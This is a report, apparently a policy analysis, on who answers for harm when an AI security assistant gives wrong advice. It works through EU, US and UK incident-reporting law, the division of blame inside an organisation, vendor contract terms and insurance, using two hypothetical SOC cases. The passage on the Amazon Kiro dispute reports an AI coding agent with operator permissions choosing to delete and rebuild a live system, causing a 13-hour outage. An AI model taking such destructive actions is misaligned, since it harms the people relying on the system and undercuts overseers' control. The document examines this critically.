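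Older systems get a further exemption. If a vendor lawfully puts a type of system on the market before the cut-off date in Article 111, it can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A vendor that replaces its language model every few months will therefore have to judge whether each new model is a significant change. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

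### European security law

NIS2 covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including managed security providers. Because it is a directive, each EU country applies it through national law. Article 21 requires appropriate and proportionate security measures, including incident handling, supply-chain security and procedures for assessing whether the measures work. An organisation's management must approve and oversee these measures.

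Article 21 sets no special test for AI advice. In Case A, a regulator could ask how the managed provider had tested the assistant, whether anyone sampled closed alerts and why an analyst had 60 alerts waiting. If the provider had neglected these things, it couldn't excuse itself by blaming the assistant. But one missed attack doesn't prove that the provider breached the article, because the law requires suitable measures, not perfect detection.

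Article 23 requires organisations to report significant incidents. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The directive defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, including their availability, so a mistaken shutdown can qualify even if no attacker is involved.

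The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets detailed rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms, including a duty to manage risks from technology suppliers. A firm that hires an outside SOC remains fully responsible for its own compliance. DORA's first reporting deadline is shorter than NIS2's. If the managed provider in Case A also served a bank and made a similar mistake there, the bank could have to notify its regulator within four hours of classifying the incident as major.

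Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the security of their products. Most of the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027. A security assistant that runs only as an online service may fall outside the Act, unless it supports a product that the Act covers.

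The Cyber Resilience Act deals with security rather than accuracy, so the vendor in Case A may have no vulnerability to report if the assistant simply misread the logs. If the attacker labelled the theft as a backup to deceive the assistant, the vendor would find it harder to argue that nobody had exploited a weakness. The July amendment to the AI Act keeps this distinction. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but the vendor must still show that the system is accurate.

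The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies where personal data is involved. It covers organisations outside the NIS2 sectors, so the freight company isn't exempt even if it isn't critical infrastructure.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

Rules adopted by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2023 require listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but not the technical details of its response. Annual reports must also describe how the company manages cybersecurity risk. Neither requirement deals specifically with AI advice.

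In October 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance on applying its existing cybersecurity rules to AI risks, without adding new requirements. The guidance mainly covers attackers who use AI, leaks of confidential data and dependence on suppliers. The department also recognises AI's benefits for defence. A bank could use the guidance's approach to risk assessment and supplier checks to govern an AI adviser, but the guidance doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

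The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many US organisations to report attacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The duty depends on a final rule from CISA, which proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. An organisation should check the final rule and its effective date before building a procedure around the proposed one.

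The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. As introduced, it would extend existing security regulations to medium-sized and large managed service providers and shorten the deadline for a first incident report. Even if Parliament passes the bill, many of its duties will start only when ministers make further regulations. Until then, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 continue to apply to essential services and some digital services, which usually have 72 hours to report an incident.

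### What organisations must report

The table compares the main reporting duties. The CIRCIA row follows the 2024 proposal, and the UK row follows the bill as introduced.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must the report mention AI advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident that a high-risk system caused or probably caused | Normally 15 days, but 2 for critical infrastructure and 10 for a death | National market surveillance authority | Yes, because the report concerns the AI system |
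| NIS2, Article 23 | Significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month after the notification | National incident response team or regulator | No, but the final report must give the likely threat or root cause |
| DORA | Major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after classification and at most 24 after awareness, followed by two further reports | Financial regulator | No, but the final report must analyse root causes |
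| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, then a final report | National response team and the EU agency ENISA | No, unless the AI is the vulnerable product |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data that is likely to put people at risk | 72 hours after awareness | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | No |
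| SEC rules | Material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The public, through a filing | No |
| New York financial rules | Qualifying cybersecurity incident, including some at suppliers | 72 hours after the firm determines that it occurred | Department of Financial Services | No |
| CIRCIA | Substantial incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours, or 24 after a ransom payment | CISA | No |
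| UK bill | Incident with a significant actual or potential effect on a regulated service | First notice in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Sector regulator and the national response team | No |

Most of these deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident or assesses its seriousness. A missed threat therefore delays the report as well as the response. In Case A, an analyst looked at the alert at 02:10 but didn't recognise an attack, so the freight company probably wasn't yet aware of a data breach in the legal sense. The company could meet the 72-hour GDPR deadline even though it reported the theft more than nine days after it happened. A regulator could still ask whether better procedures would have revealed the theft sooner.

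### Applying the duties to Cases A and B

In Case A, the GDPR almost certainly requires the freight company to report the exposure of 8,000 people's data. The company may also have to tell those people, depending on what the attacker took. If the managed provider handles the data on the company's behalf, the provider must tell the company about the breach without undue delay.

Whether NIS2 applies to the freight company depends on how it carries freight. The directive covers railway companies, airlines, shipping companies, and postal and courier services, but generally not ordinary road hauliers. The managed provider is in a listed sector, but it could argue that it had no reportable incident of its own, because the attacker broke into the customer's systems and the provider's monitoring service kept running. If the freight company is a road haulier, possibly nobody has to report the ransomware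 attack under NIS2.

Case B involves no attacker and no data leak. If NIS2 covers the freight company, a 14-hour stoppage costing 600,000 euros would probably count as a significant incident. US rules are less likely to apply because the analyst, though acting on bad advice, had permission to isolate the server. The SEC's definition requires an "unauthorized occurrence", and CIRCIA concerns incidents that happen without lawful authority.

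The root-cause question in NIS2 could also make the AI error easier to leave out of the report on Case A, the more expensive case, than out of the report on Case B. In Case A, the company could accurately name a stolen password or an unpatched system as the cause, because the wrong label explains only why the attack continued for nine days. In Case B, the company would have to explain why the analyst isolated a healthy server to answer honestly, and that explanation leads directly to the assistant.

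### Does security law leave a gap?

Organisations arguably don't need separate duties for AI advice. Security law already requires them to manage their risks, and customers suffer the same harm whether an analyst, a fixed rule or a language model misses an attack. A law that regulates the tool can also become outdated when vendors change the tool. Extra paperwork might discourage SOCs from using assistants that help them find more attacks. In Bono's trial, Microsoft's agent appeared to help analysts find more attacks per minute of their time.

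Regulators can also investigate AI errors without a special law. Under NIS2, they can request documents and order security audits. A regulator that suspects over-reliance on an assistant can ask for the acceptance test and the results of blind samples. The organisation can't refuse on the ground that the AI Act doesn't class the assistant as high-risk.

Regulators can't investigate an assistant's bad advice unless they know it may have contributed to an incident. Suppose the same assistant mistakes data theft for backups at 30 companies in ten countries. Some of the companies fall outside NIS2. Others report a stolen password as the cause, and the rest never learn that an analyst relied on the assistant. Each regulator sees a few attacks that seem unrelated. The vendor is best placed to notice the pattern, but Article 73 of the EU AI Act doesn't require it to report anything unless the assistant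 is high-risk.

Adding up the existing reports wouldn't reveal the pattern either. NIS2 requires countries to send ENISA anonymised summaries of incidents every three months, but these can't include a cause that nobody recorded. Many false alarms would also be missing, because taking a server offline for 20 minutes rarely causes enough harm to report.

The objection is therefore convincing about evidence but less so about duties, because a SOC that uses an untested adviser may already be breaking security law. Classifying every adviser as high-risk would repeat some existing obligations. It would be cheaper to add a question to final incident reports about whether an automated verdict delayed detection or led to a harmful response. Organisations that answered yes would name the product and version. The question belongs in the final report because few organisations could answer it reliably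 within 24 hours.

Regulators could then compare failures across customers and ask a vendor about repeated ones. They still wouldn't learn the adviser's error rate, because incident reports leave out the alerts it judged correctly and the missed attacks that nobody discovered. Organisations can already include this information voluntarily when they describe the root cause, but only if the investigator knows that the analyst used an AI adviser and can find out what it advised.

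## Who answers for the decision inside the organisation

Security laws place most duties on organisations, which must then work out which of their own people answers for a decision. In Case A, the analyst closed the alert and is the obvious candidate for blame, but the SOC manager set the queue and staffing, and the security chief approved the assistant. All three work for the managed provider, which has a board and can also answer as a company.

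### Three conditions for fair blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person's actions must have contributed to the outcome, and the person must have been able to foresee it and free to act differently. All five candidates contributed something to Case A, so the first condition doesn't separate them. It is more useful to ask whether each candidate's role carried a duty to prevent the mistake. An analyst at the next desk might also have been able to check the alert, but had no duty to do so.

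| Candidate | Knowledge of the risk | Power to act otherwise | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Probably knew that the assistant made mistakes, but perhaps not that it confused thefts with backups | Could have investigated this alert, but not all 60 as thoroughly | Deciding whether to close the alert |
| SOC manager | Could see how many alerts were waiting | Could have reordered the queue, called in staff or restricted the assistant | Giving analysts enough time to check |
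| Security chief | Should have known from testing how often the assistant missed thefts | Could have delayed or limited its approval | Approving only tools fit for their use |
| Board | May not have known about this assistant, but should have known that the SOC relied on AI | Could have asked for test results and paid for more staff | Overseeing security risk |
| Managed provider | Its staff knew most of this between them, though perhaps nobody knew all of it | Could have changed the tool, the staffing and the procedures | Delivering the monitoring it sold |

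Whether it is fair to blame the analyst depends on how many alerts were waiting. If a proper check of a file-access alert takes 15 minutes, an analyst can complete 32 in an eight-hour shift, so a queue of 60 would leave many without a proper check. Blaming the analyst is fair if something distinguished this alert from the others, such as a procedure that required looking at the backup schedule before closing any alert about bulk file access. If nothing did, the analyst's only mistake may have been choosing the wrong alerts to check.

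The analyst may also have assumed that the assistant had access to the schedule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar assumption in 1988, when the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains didn't challenge the Vincennes because they thought its automated Aegis system gave its crew information that their own ships lacked. The analyst's mistake was understandable if nobody had explained what information the assistant had access to.

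The manager has a weaker excuse if a queue of 60 alerts was normal at night. If the manager had asked for more staff, much of the blame would move to whoever refused. The security chief might cite competition as a reason for adopting the assistant. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that "the pressure to adopt is immense", but the chief could have approved the assistant for low-risk alerts only. If the queue was normal and nobody had tested the assistant on backups, the manager and the security chief deserve more blame than the analyst.

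### Many hands and familiar excuses

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The usual solutions are to blame whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that both distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to judge each person by what they caused and what they could have known and done.

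Organisations make it hard to assign responsibility when they accept weak excuses. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines several. The analyst in Case A might say that any colleague would have closed the alert too. If that excuses one analyst, it excuses all of them, and nobody is responsible. The security chief might say that they didn't know about this particular failure. Thompson argues that executives are responsible even for a specific mistake they didn't foresee, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Given the published research on AI triage and automation bias, a security chief can hardly claim not to have known. People who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they didn't choose the options, but they are still responsible for the option they picked.

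Even a careful division of blame may not account for all the harm because, as Thompson notes, an organisation can do more harm than its members' individual faults add up to. Three hurried minutes, an overlong queue and a missing test seem like ordinary failings compared with a loss of 4 million euros and the exposure of 8,000 people's data. He proposes naming people in advance who must look for faults in how the organisation works and get them corrected, so that if they fail to, it is clear whom to blame next time.

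In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing and named three further barriers to accountability: developers treat "bugs" as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and software companies keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits the essay. A SOC manager who says that all language models sometimes invent things is treating bugs as unavoidable, and an analyst who says that the assistant called it a backup is blaming the computer.

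Cooper and colleagues combine this with the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which a person must explain their conduct to a "forum" that can question them, judge them and perhaps penalise them. This helps with Case A because the candidates answer to different forums. The analyst must account to the manager for three minutes' work. The security chief must explain to the board how the assistant was approved. The provider must account to the freight company for the whole service, and it can't do that by naming the analyst.

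### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias takes a more radical view in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that nobody can fairly be blamed for some machine errors. The argument starts with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns down the house during normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. This division is fair because the specification lets the operator control the machine.

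Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. Their behaviour comes from training and experience. Their makers can't work it out from the program, and neither makers nor operators can predict it in a given case. He concludes that, since responsibility requires knowledge and control, nobody is responsible for a growing class of machine actions.

Matthias rejects expert verification of the output as a solution in his example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. He adds that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, or because the machine has more information than its supervisor. Both problems can arise in a SOC. For example, a provider that could afford a full human investigation of every alert would have less reason to buy an assistant.

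The main objection is that there is no gap in responsibility, because someone always chose to deploy the tool. The security chief in Case A knew that nobody could predict the assistant's answers and approved it anyway. On this view, anyone who chooses an unpredictable tool accepts responsibility for its mistakes.

A decision to accept a risk can be good even when the harm occurs. Suppose the provider's customers face 50 attacks a year, and its analysts used to miss 5% of them. The security chief introduces a well-tested assistant with proper checks, and the miss rate falls to 1%. The expected number of missed attacks drops from 2.5 a year to 0.5. If one of the remaining missed attacks hits the freight company, blaming the chief would punish a decision that prevents about two misses a year.

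Even if nobody is to blame for that miss, someone must still explain it and try to prevent the next one, so there can still be accountability. In Case A as it stands, the objection is the stronger argument. If nobody tested the assistant on backups, the security chief could have foreseen the mistake and reduced the risk. A true gap in blame appears only once an organisation has taken reasonable care. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance.

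### The moral crumple zone

Organisations may be more likely to blame the wrong person than to find nobody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of its nearest human operator.

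One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which gave a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began. A presidential commission identified these wider failings but still wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor.

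In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver may have been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She may well have been at fault, but the company had given her the kind of monitoring task that people are known to do badly.

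Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered no dose. The public mostly blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that investigators had months to find the software error before the story broke, and that the technicians had no way to see it. The analyst in Case A is more exposed to blame, because the logs were available and a signed ticket names the person who closed the alert. To judge the analyst fairly, a provider should examine the workload and the tool before it announces a cause.

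### Amazon and the Kiro dispute

Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, became the subject of a dispute over whether to blame a tool or its user. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system in December 2025 and that the agent chose to delete and rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent had an operator's permissions and no second person had to approve its changes.

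Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". In a separate statement that The Decoder quotes, Amazon said the second incident hadn't affected a customer-facing cloud service. The two statements are compatible if the second incident affected only other Amazon systems.

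Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, but AI may still have contributed, since an engineer with the same permissions might not have deleted the system. "User error" is also an incomplete description, because Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, a procedural change that an individual engineer couldn't have imposed. Leadership had also set a goal of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, so engineers may have felt less free to avoid the tool.

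Kiro made the change itself, so the case is only partly comparable to one where an AI only gives advice. A SOC could give the same explanation even more easily, because an analyst closes each alert or isolates each server. "Analyst error" would be literally true in Case A but leave out the queue and the missing test.

### When security chiefs face legal action

Two US cases made security chiefs worry about personal liability. Neither concerned AI advice, and neither punished anyone merely for missing an attack.

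Joseph Sullivan was Uber's security chief in 2016, when hackers told the company that they had copied data on about 57 million users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to it days before. He arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 through its programme for rewarding people who report security weaknesses. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber didn't tell the FTC about the breach until new management disclosed it a year later.

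In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony, both for hiding the breach rather than for failing to prevent it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

The second case followed a 2020 attack in which intruders hid malicious code in SolarWinds software updates that many companies and government agencies installed. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about poor security practices, including in a statement on the company's website. In July 2024, a court dismissed most of the case but let a narrow set of fraud claims about security disclosures continue, including claims against Brown, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily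 Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025).

The SEC dropped those claims with prejudice on 20 November 2025, so it can't bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of discretion that doesn't necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. Brown was not found liable, but the court never ruled on whether the remaining allegations were true.

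For a security chief who uses an AI adviser, the closest parallel to SolarWinds would be a false description of the safeguards. Suppose the provider in Case A were a listed company and told investors that expert analysts thoroughly verify every AI verdict. If the security chief approved that statement knowing that analysts spent three minutes on each alert, the chief could face more personal risk from the statement than from the missed attack. The parallel to Sullivan would be hiding the wrong label from a regulator already investigating the provider.

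### What NIS2 asks of boards

Article 20 of the EU's NIS2 directive requires an organisation's management body, usually its board or executive directors, to approve and oversee its security measures. EU countries must ensure that management bodies can be held liable if the organisation breaches Article 21, which governs those measures. Members of these bodies must also take training in identifying risks and judging security practices.

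In Case A, Article 20 would apply to the managed provider's board if the provider is large enough for NIS2 to cover it. Directors can be held liable under the article only if the organisation has breached Article 21, and a missed attack isn't always a breach. But directors who had approved the use of AI in triage without asking about testing or workload would struggle to show that they had overseen it. The training requirement would also make it harder for them to argue that the subject was too technical.

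National law determines what liability means for an individual director. Regulators have an additional power over the more important organisations, which NIS2 calls essential entities. If one of these organisations ignores orders to correct its failings, the regulator can ask for a temporary ban on its chief executive acting as a manager. Article 20 doesn't cover a security chief who isn't part of the management body.

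### One owner for each duty

The practical remedy is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Nathan Olson, a manager at the advisory firm Baker Tilly, said in IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* that AI problems usually start with "unclear ownership and human over-trust". The SiliconANGLE analysis *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) says companies that use AI agents should define who can act, who can stop the action, who can prove what happened and who pays. The managed provider in Case A could divide its internal duties as follows, with a named person in each role.

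| Duty | Owner | Power the owner needs | Action that could have helped in Case A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Security chief | Refuse or withdraw approval | Test the assistant on thefts that resemble backups |
| Setting permitted uses | Head of detection | Restrict the assistant by customer and type of alert | Bar advice on bulk file access until the assistant has the customer's backup schedule |
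| Managing review workload | SOC manager | Call in staff or suspend AI-assisted closures | Act before 60 alerts are waiting |
| Making the individual decision | Analyst on duty | Reject the advice, escalate the alert or leave it open | Compare the file access with the schedule |
| Following up | Head of incident review | Reopen alerts and report directly to the board | Recheck a sample of closed alerts within days |

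Each owner can delegate work but still has to explain the result. Giving owners the powers they need matters as much as naming them, because an owner without those powers is a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures they had little control over. If the SOC manager has no budget for extra staff and no authority to suspend the assistant, the person who withheld those powers should own the workload.

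The manager needs to set a limit on how many alerts each analyst checks per shift, and to act when the volume exceeds it. If an analyst has six hours a shift for investigations and a proper check takes 15 minutes, the limit is 24 alerts. Sixty alerts would need three analysts. If only one is available, the head of detection has to decide which alerts can safely get a shorter check, rather than leaving the analyst to decide alone during the shift.

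The head of incident review has the role closest to Thompson's overseer, who needs both independence and knowledge. These can conflict, because the people who know a SOC best are often friends with those they must judge. A former analyst who no longer reports to the SOC manager would be a reasonable compromise. The board should approve the whole allocation and see the review results. The freight company also needs someone responsible for keeping the backup schedule current and answering the phone at night.

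The same allocation works for Case B. The head of detection could require the customer's consent before anyone isolates the dispatch server, and the analyst would be responsible for obtaining it. The head of incident review would find out why reconnecting the server took 14 hours.

### Protecting analysts who disagree

Giving analysts the power to reject advice achieves little if using it damages their careers. Analysts who question the assistant will sometimes overrule a correct verdict, as some did in Microsoft's phishing trial, and that takes extra time. If a SOC penalises those mistakes but excuses anyone who followed the assistant, agreeing becomes the safe choice. The provider should therefore judge an override by the evidence the analyst had at the time, and managers shouldn't set targets for how often analysts agree with the assistant. Speed targets should exclude alerts that an analyst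 has escalated for a stated reason.

Analysts also deserve recognition for overriding the assistant when it is wrong. An essay on AIhub argues that people prevent many failures by quietly correcting an AI system's errors, and that the system then gets credit for being reliable. If the provider records each correction, the analyst gets the credit and the security chief learns how often the assistant is wrong.

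Analysts need similar protection when they report errors, including alerts they wrongly closed. In Case A, an analyst who reported doubts the next morning could have given the company eight days to stop the attacker, but someone who fears dismissal may stay silent. EU whistleblowing law protects employees who report breaches of certain laws, including those on network security, but mislabelling an alert isn't necessarily a breach. The provider's policy has to protect analysts who report other errors, and let them report to the head of incident review without going through the SOC manager.

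Protection from punishment for mistakes shouldn't cover concealment or recklessness, such as altering a ticket or approving a whole queue unread. Thompson criticises the commission on the September 11 attacks for declining to judge individuals, arguing that an inquiry that ignores individual decisions gives future decision-makers too little guidance. A SOC can record who made each decision and why without punishing every mistake. Analysts are more likely to keep honest records if they trust the SOC to distinguish mistakes from concealment and recklessness.

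## Contracts and insurance

Who pays for the 4 million euros lost in Case A depends mostly on the contracts and insurance policies the companies signed before the attack, so deciding who was at fault inside the managed provider doesn't settle it. The freight company has a contract with the provider, the provider has one with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the model developer.

### What vendors promise

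The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, a 2025 copy of Microsoft's customer agreement, and the general terms of the security vendor CrowdStrike. An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of claims that other people bring.

| Company | Accuracy | Customer's duty | Excluded losses | Cap on damages | Indemnity for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
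| Anthropic | No warranty that output is accurate or complete | Check facts independently and decide where a person should review output | Indirect losses, including lost profits, business and data | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property claims only |
| OpenAI | No warranty that output is accurate, but the service must broadly match its documentation | Take sole responsibility for judging accuracy | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Payments in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Intellectual property claims only |
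| Microsoft | Online services must meet agreed service levels, with no other warranty | Defend Microsoft if the customer's use harms a third party | Indirect losses, lost revenue and profits, and business interruption | Subscription fees for the product in the 12 months before the incident, with the same exceptions | Intellectual property claims only |
| CrowdStrike | No guarantee of finding every threat, but the product must broadly match its documentation | Not hold CrowdStrike responsible for threats it doesn't find | Lost profits, revenue and data, and other consequential losses | Fees for the product or service over its subscription term | Intellectual property claims only |

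OpenAI's current agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 and keeps the 12-month cap, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* from ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks such terms.

None of the four companies promises that its advice will be correct. The nearest thing is a promise that the product will match its documentation. Only 17% of AI contracts included that promise, and 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, according to 2025 figures from TermScout and Stanford CodeX that State of AI quotes.

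CrowdStrike's warranty covers only reproducible failures. If an assistant mislabels a theft once but labels it correctly on the next run, the warranty may not cover the error. Even if it does, the customer gets only a correction, a workaround or a refund for the unused part of the subscription. CrowdStrike also promises to perform its services to professional standards. If it breaks that promise, the remedy is to repeat the work or refund the fee, but repeating the analysis nine days later would have been useless in Case A.

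The indemnities don't cover wrong security advice either. A vendor might have to defend a customer if a publisher sued over text copied in an assistant's report, but not if the customer were sued because the report mistook data theft for a backup. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) explicitly extend its indemnity to the model's output, but only for intellectual property claims.

Customers also indemnify providers. OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes customers cover third-party claims related to applications they build, with no cap. If the 8,000 people in Case A sued OpenAI over a vendor's assistant, the vendor could have to pay. Microsoft's terms for online services make customers cover claims arising from uses in which a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. This indemnity is also uncapped, and it applies even if someone alleges that Microsoft was negligent.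 A water company should read that clause before connecting an AI adviser to its control systems.

### Passing on the duty to check

Vendors can pass the duty to check AI output to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that repeat Anthropic's warning not to rely on factual statements without checking them. If every company in Case A did the same, the duty would fall to an analyst who had three minutes to deal with the alert.

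Recent changes to vendors' terms also place responsibility on customers. OpenAI's service terms, updated on 13 November 2026, make customers responsible for what its agents do and for overseeing them in proportion to the possible consequences. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists terms added in August on customers' responsibility for decisions they base on its professional services, which include parts of its managed security service, Defender Experts.

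Microsoft has also included its AI assistant, Security Copilot, in the Microsoft 365 E5 subscription since January 2026, which makes Microsoft's liability cap harder to calculate. A customer could argue that a full year of E5 fees counts toward the cap, while Microsoft could argue for a smaller amount. A buyer should get the agreed basis for the cap in writing.

These terms are sensible in one respect, since a model developer doesn't know the freight company's backup schedule and can't see how many alerts are waiting. But the vendor knows more than its customers about how the assistant fails, and can fix an error for all of them at once. Terms that leave customers with nearly all the cost of errors give the vendor less reason to fix them.

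### Tracing the loss in Case A

Suppose the provider's contract caps its liability at a year's fees of 240,000 euros, and the vendor's liability to the provider is capped at 60,000. The freight company also has a cyber policy that pays up to 2.5 million above a retention of 250,000, which is the part of a loss that the company bears itself. If the insurer accepts the whole loss, the provider pays up to its cap and a court would enforce both caps, the freight company carries:

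4,000,000 − 2,500,000 − 240,000 = 1,260,000 euros

| Party | Final cost in euros | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber insurer | 2,500,000 | 62.5% |
| Freight company | 1,260,000 | 31.5% |
| Managed provider | 180,000 | 4.5% |
| Vendor | 60,000 | 1.5% |

The companies that supplied and used the assistant together pay 6% of the loss. The provider recovers at most a quarter of the 240,000 it pays. That share shrinks if the same error affects several customers, because a cap based on annual fees usually covers all claims together, as it explicitly does in CrowdStrike's terms. If the assistant made the same mistake at 30 similar customers, the provider could owe 7.2 million and recover only 60,000, less than 1%.

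The table doesn't include the model developer. A vendor would have difficulty recovering a loss from the developer because it had agreed to check the output and had accepted it without a warranty of accuracy. The developer's liability cap might not be an obstacle, since a vendor with many customers could pay the developer millions a year.

The freight company's loss could exceed 1.26 million, because the calculation leaves out the insurer's own claim. An insurer that pays a loss can usually take over the customer's right to recover money from whoever caused it. The freight company would bear 1.5 million if the insurer took the entire 240,000, or if the company couldn't show that the provider had broken the contract.

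The 8,000 people could also claim compensation. At 100 euros each, this would add 800,000 euros to the total, and the freight company would have to pay all of it because it has already reached the limits of its insurance policy and of the provider's liability.

Raising the policy limit by a million would save the freight company a million in Case A. Raising the provider's cap to a million would save the company 760,000. A higher cap between the vendor and the provider wouldn't save the company anything directly, but it would make the provider better able to pay.

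### Which insurance could respond

Cyber insurance covers an organisation's own costs after an attack, such as investigation, data recovery and lost income. It often also covers claims over leaked data. Professional liability insurance covers claims from customers who allege that poor work caused them a loss. IT firms often buy a version called technology errors and omissions cover. The law firm Fenwick notes that cyber and professional liability policies could traditionally cover losses involving AI even if they didn't mention AI. General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage and a few other harms, such as defamation. Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against an organisation's leaders over how they ran it.

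| Policy | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Freight company's cyber policy | Probably pays, up to its limit | Pays only if it covers mistaken shutdowns and suppliers' errors |
| Provider's professional liability policy | Could pay what the provider owes the freight company | Could pay in the same way, since it doesn't require an attacker |
| Either company's general liability policy | Probably doesn't pay, as nobody was injured and no equipment was damaged | Probably doesn't pay, for the same reason |
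| Either company's directors' cover | Pays only if someone brings a claim against its directors | Pays only if someone brings a claim against its directors |

Each answer depends on the policy's wording and what the company told the insurer when it applied. If the freight company said that analysts thoroughly investigate every alert, the insurer might use the queue of 60 to challenge the claim.

### Insuring a mistaken shutdown

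Case B is harder to insure because there was no attack. A cyber policy that covers only security breaches wouldn't pay. Some policies also cover system failures, but often only unintentional ones, and the analyst meant to disconnect the server. The freight company would have a better argument if its policy covered voluntary shutdowns, in which an organisation switches off a system because it reasonably believes an attack is under way. The assistant's warning might help show that the belief was reasonable, unless the analyst had ignored evidence against it.

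The analyst worked for the provider, so the freight company's policy would also have to cover mistakes by suppliers. If an organisation had its own SOC, its own employee would have caused the stoppage, and it would depend almost entirely on its cyber policy. Professional liability insurance covers claims from customers, not the insured organisation's own lost income.

The provider's contract may exclude the loss as well. BT, a British telecoms company, offers a managed CrowdStrike service that can quarantine devices automatically if the customer has signed a document agreeing to this. BT's terms disclaim responsibility for the effect on those devices. An exclusion for business interruption, like Microsoft's, would matter more in Case B, where almost all of the loss is interrupted business, than in Case A, where the cost of restoring systems alone might reach the provider's cap.

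With the same policy and caps as before, the freight company's share of the 600,000 euros ranges from almost nothing to the whole amount.

| Does the cyber policy cover the stoppage? | Does the provider pay up to its cap? | Freight company's cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10,000 |
| Yes | No | 250,000 |
| No | Yes | 360,000 |
| No | No | 600,000 |

Even a policy that covers the stoppage may pay little, because many policies exclude income lost during an initial waiting period. If that period is eight hours and the loss builds up evenly, about 257,000 euros of the loss counts toward the claim, only 7,000 euros more than the retention.

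### Exclusions for AI

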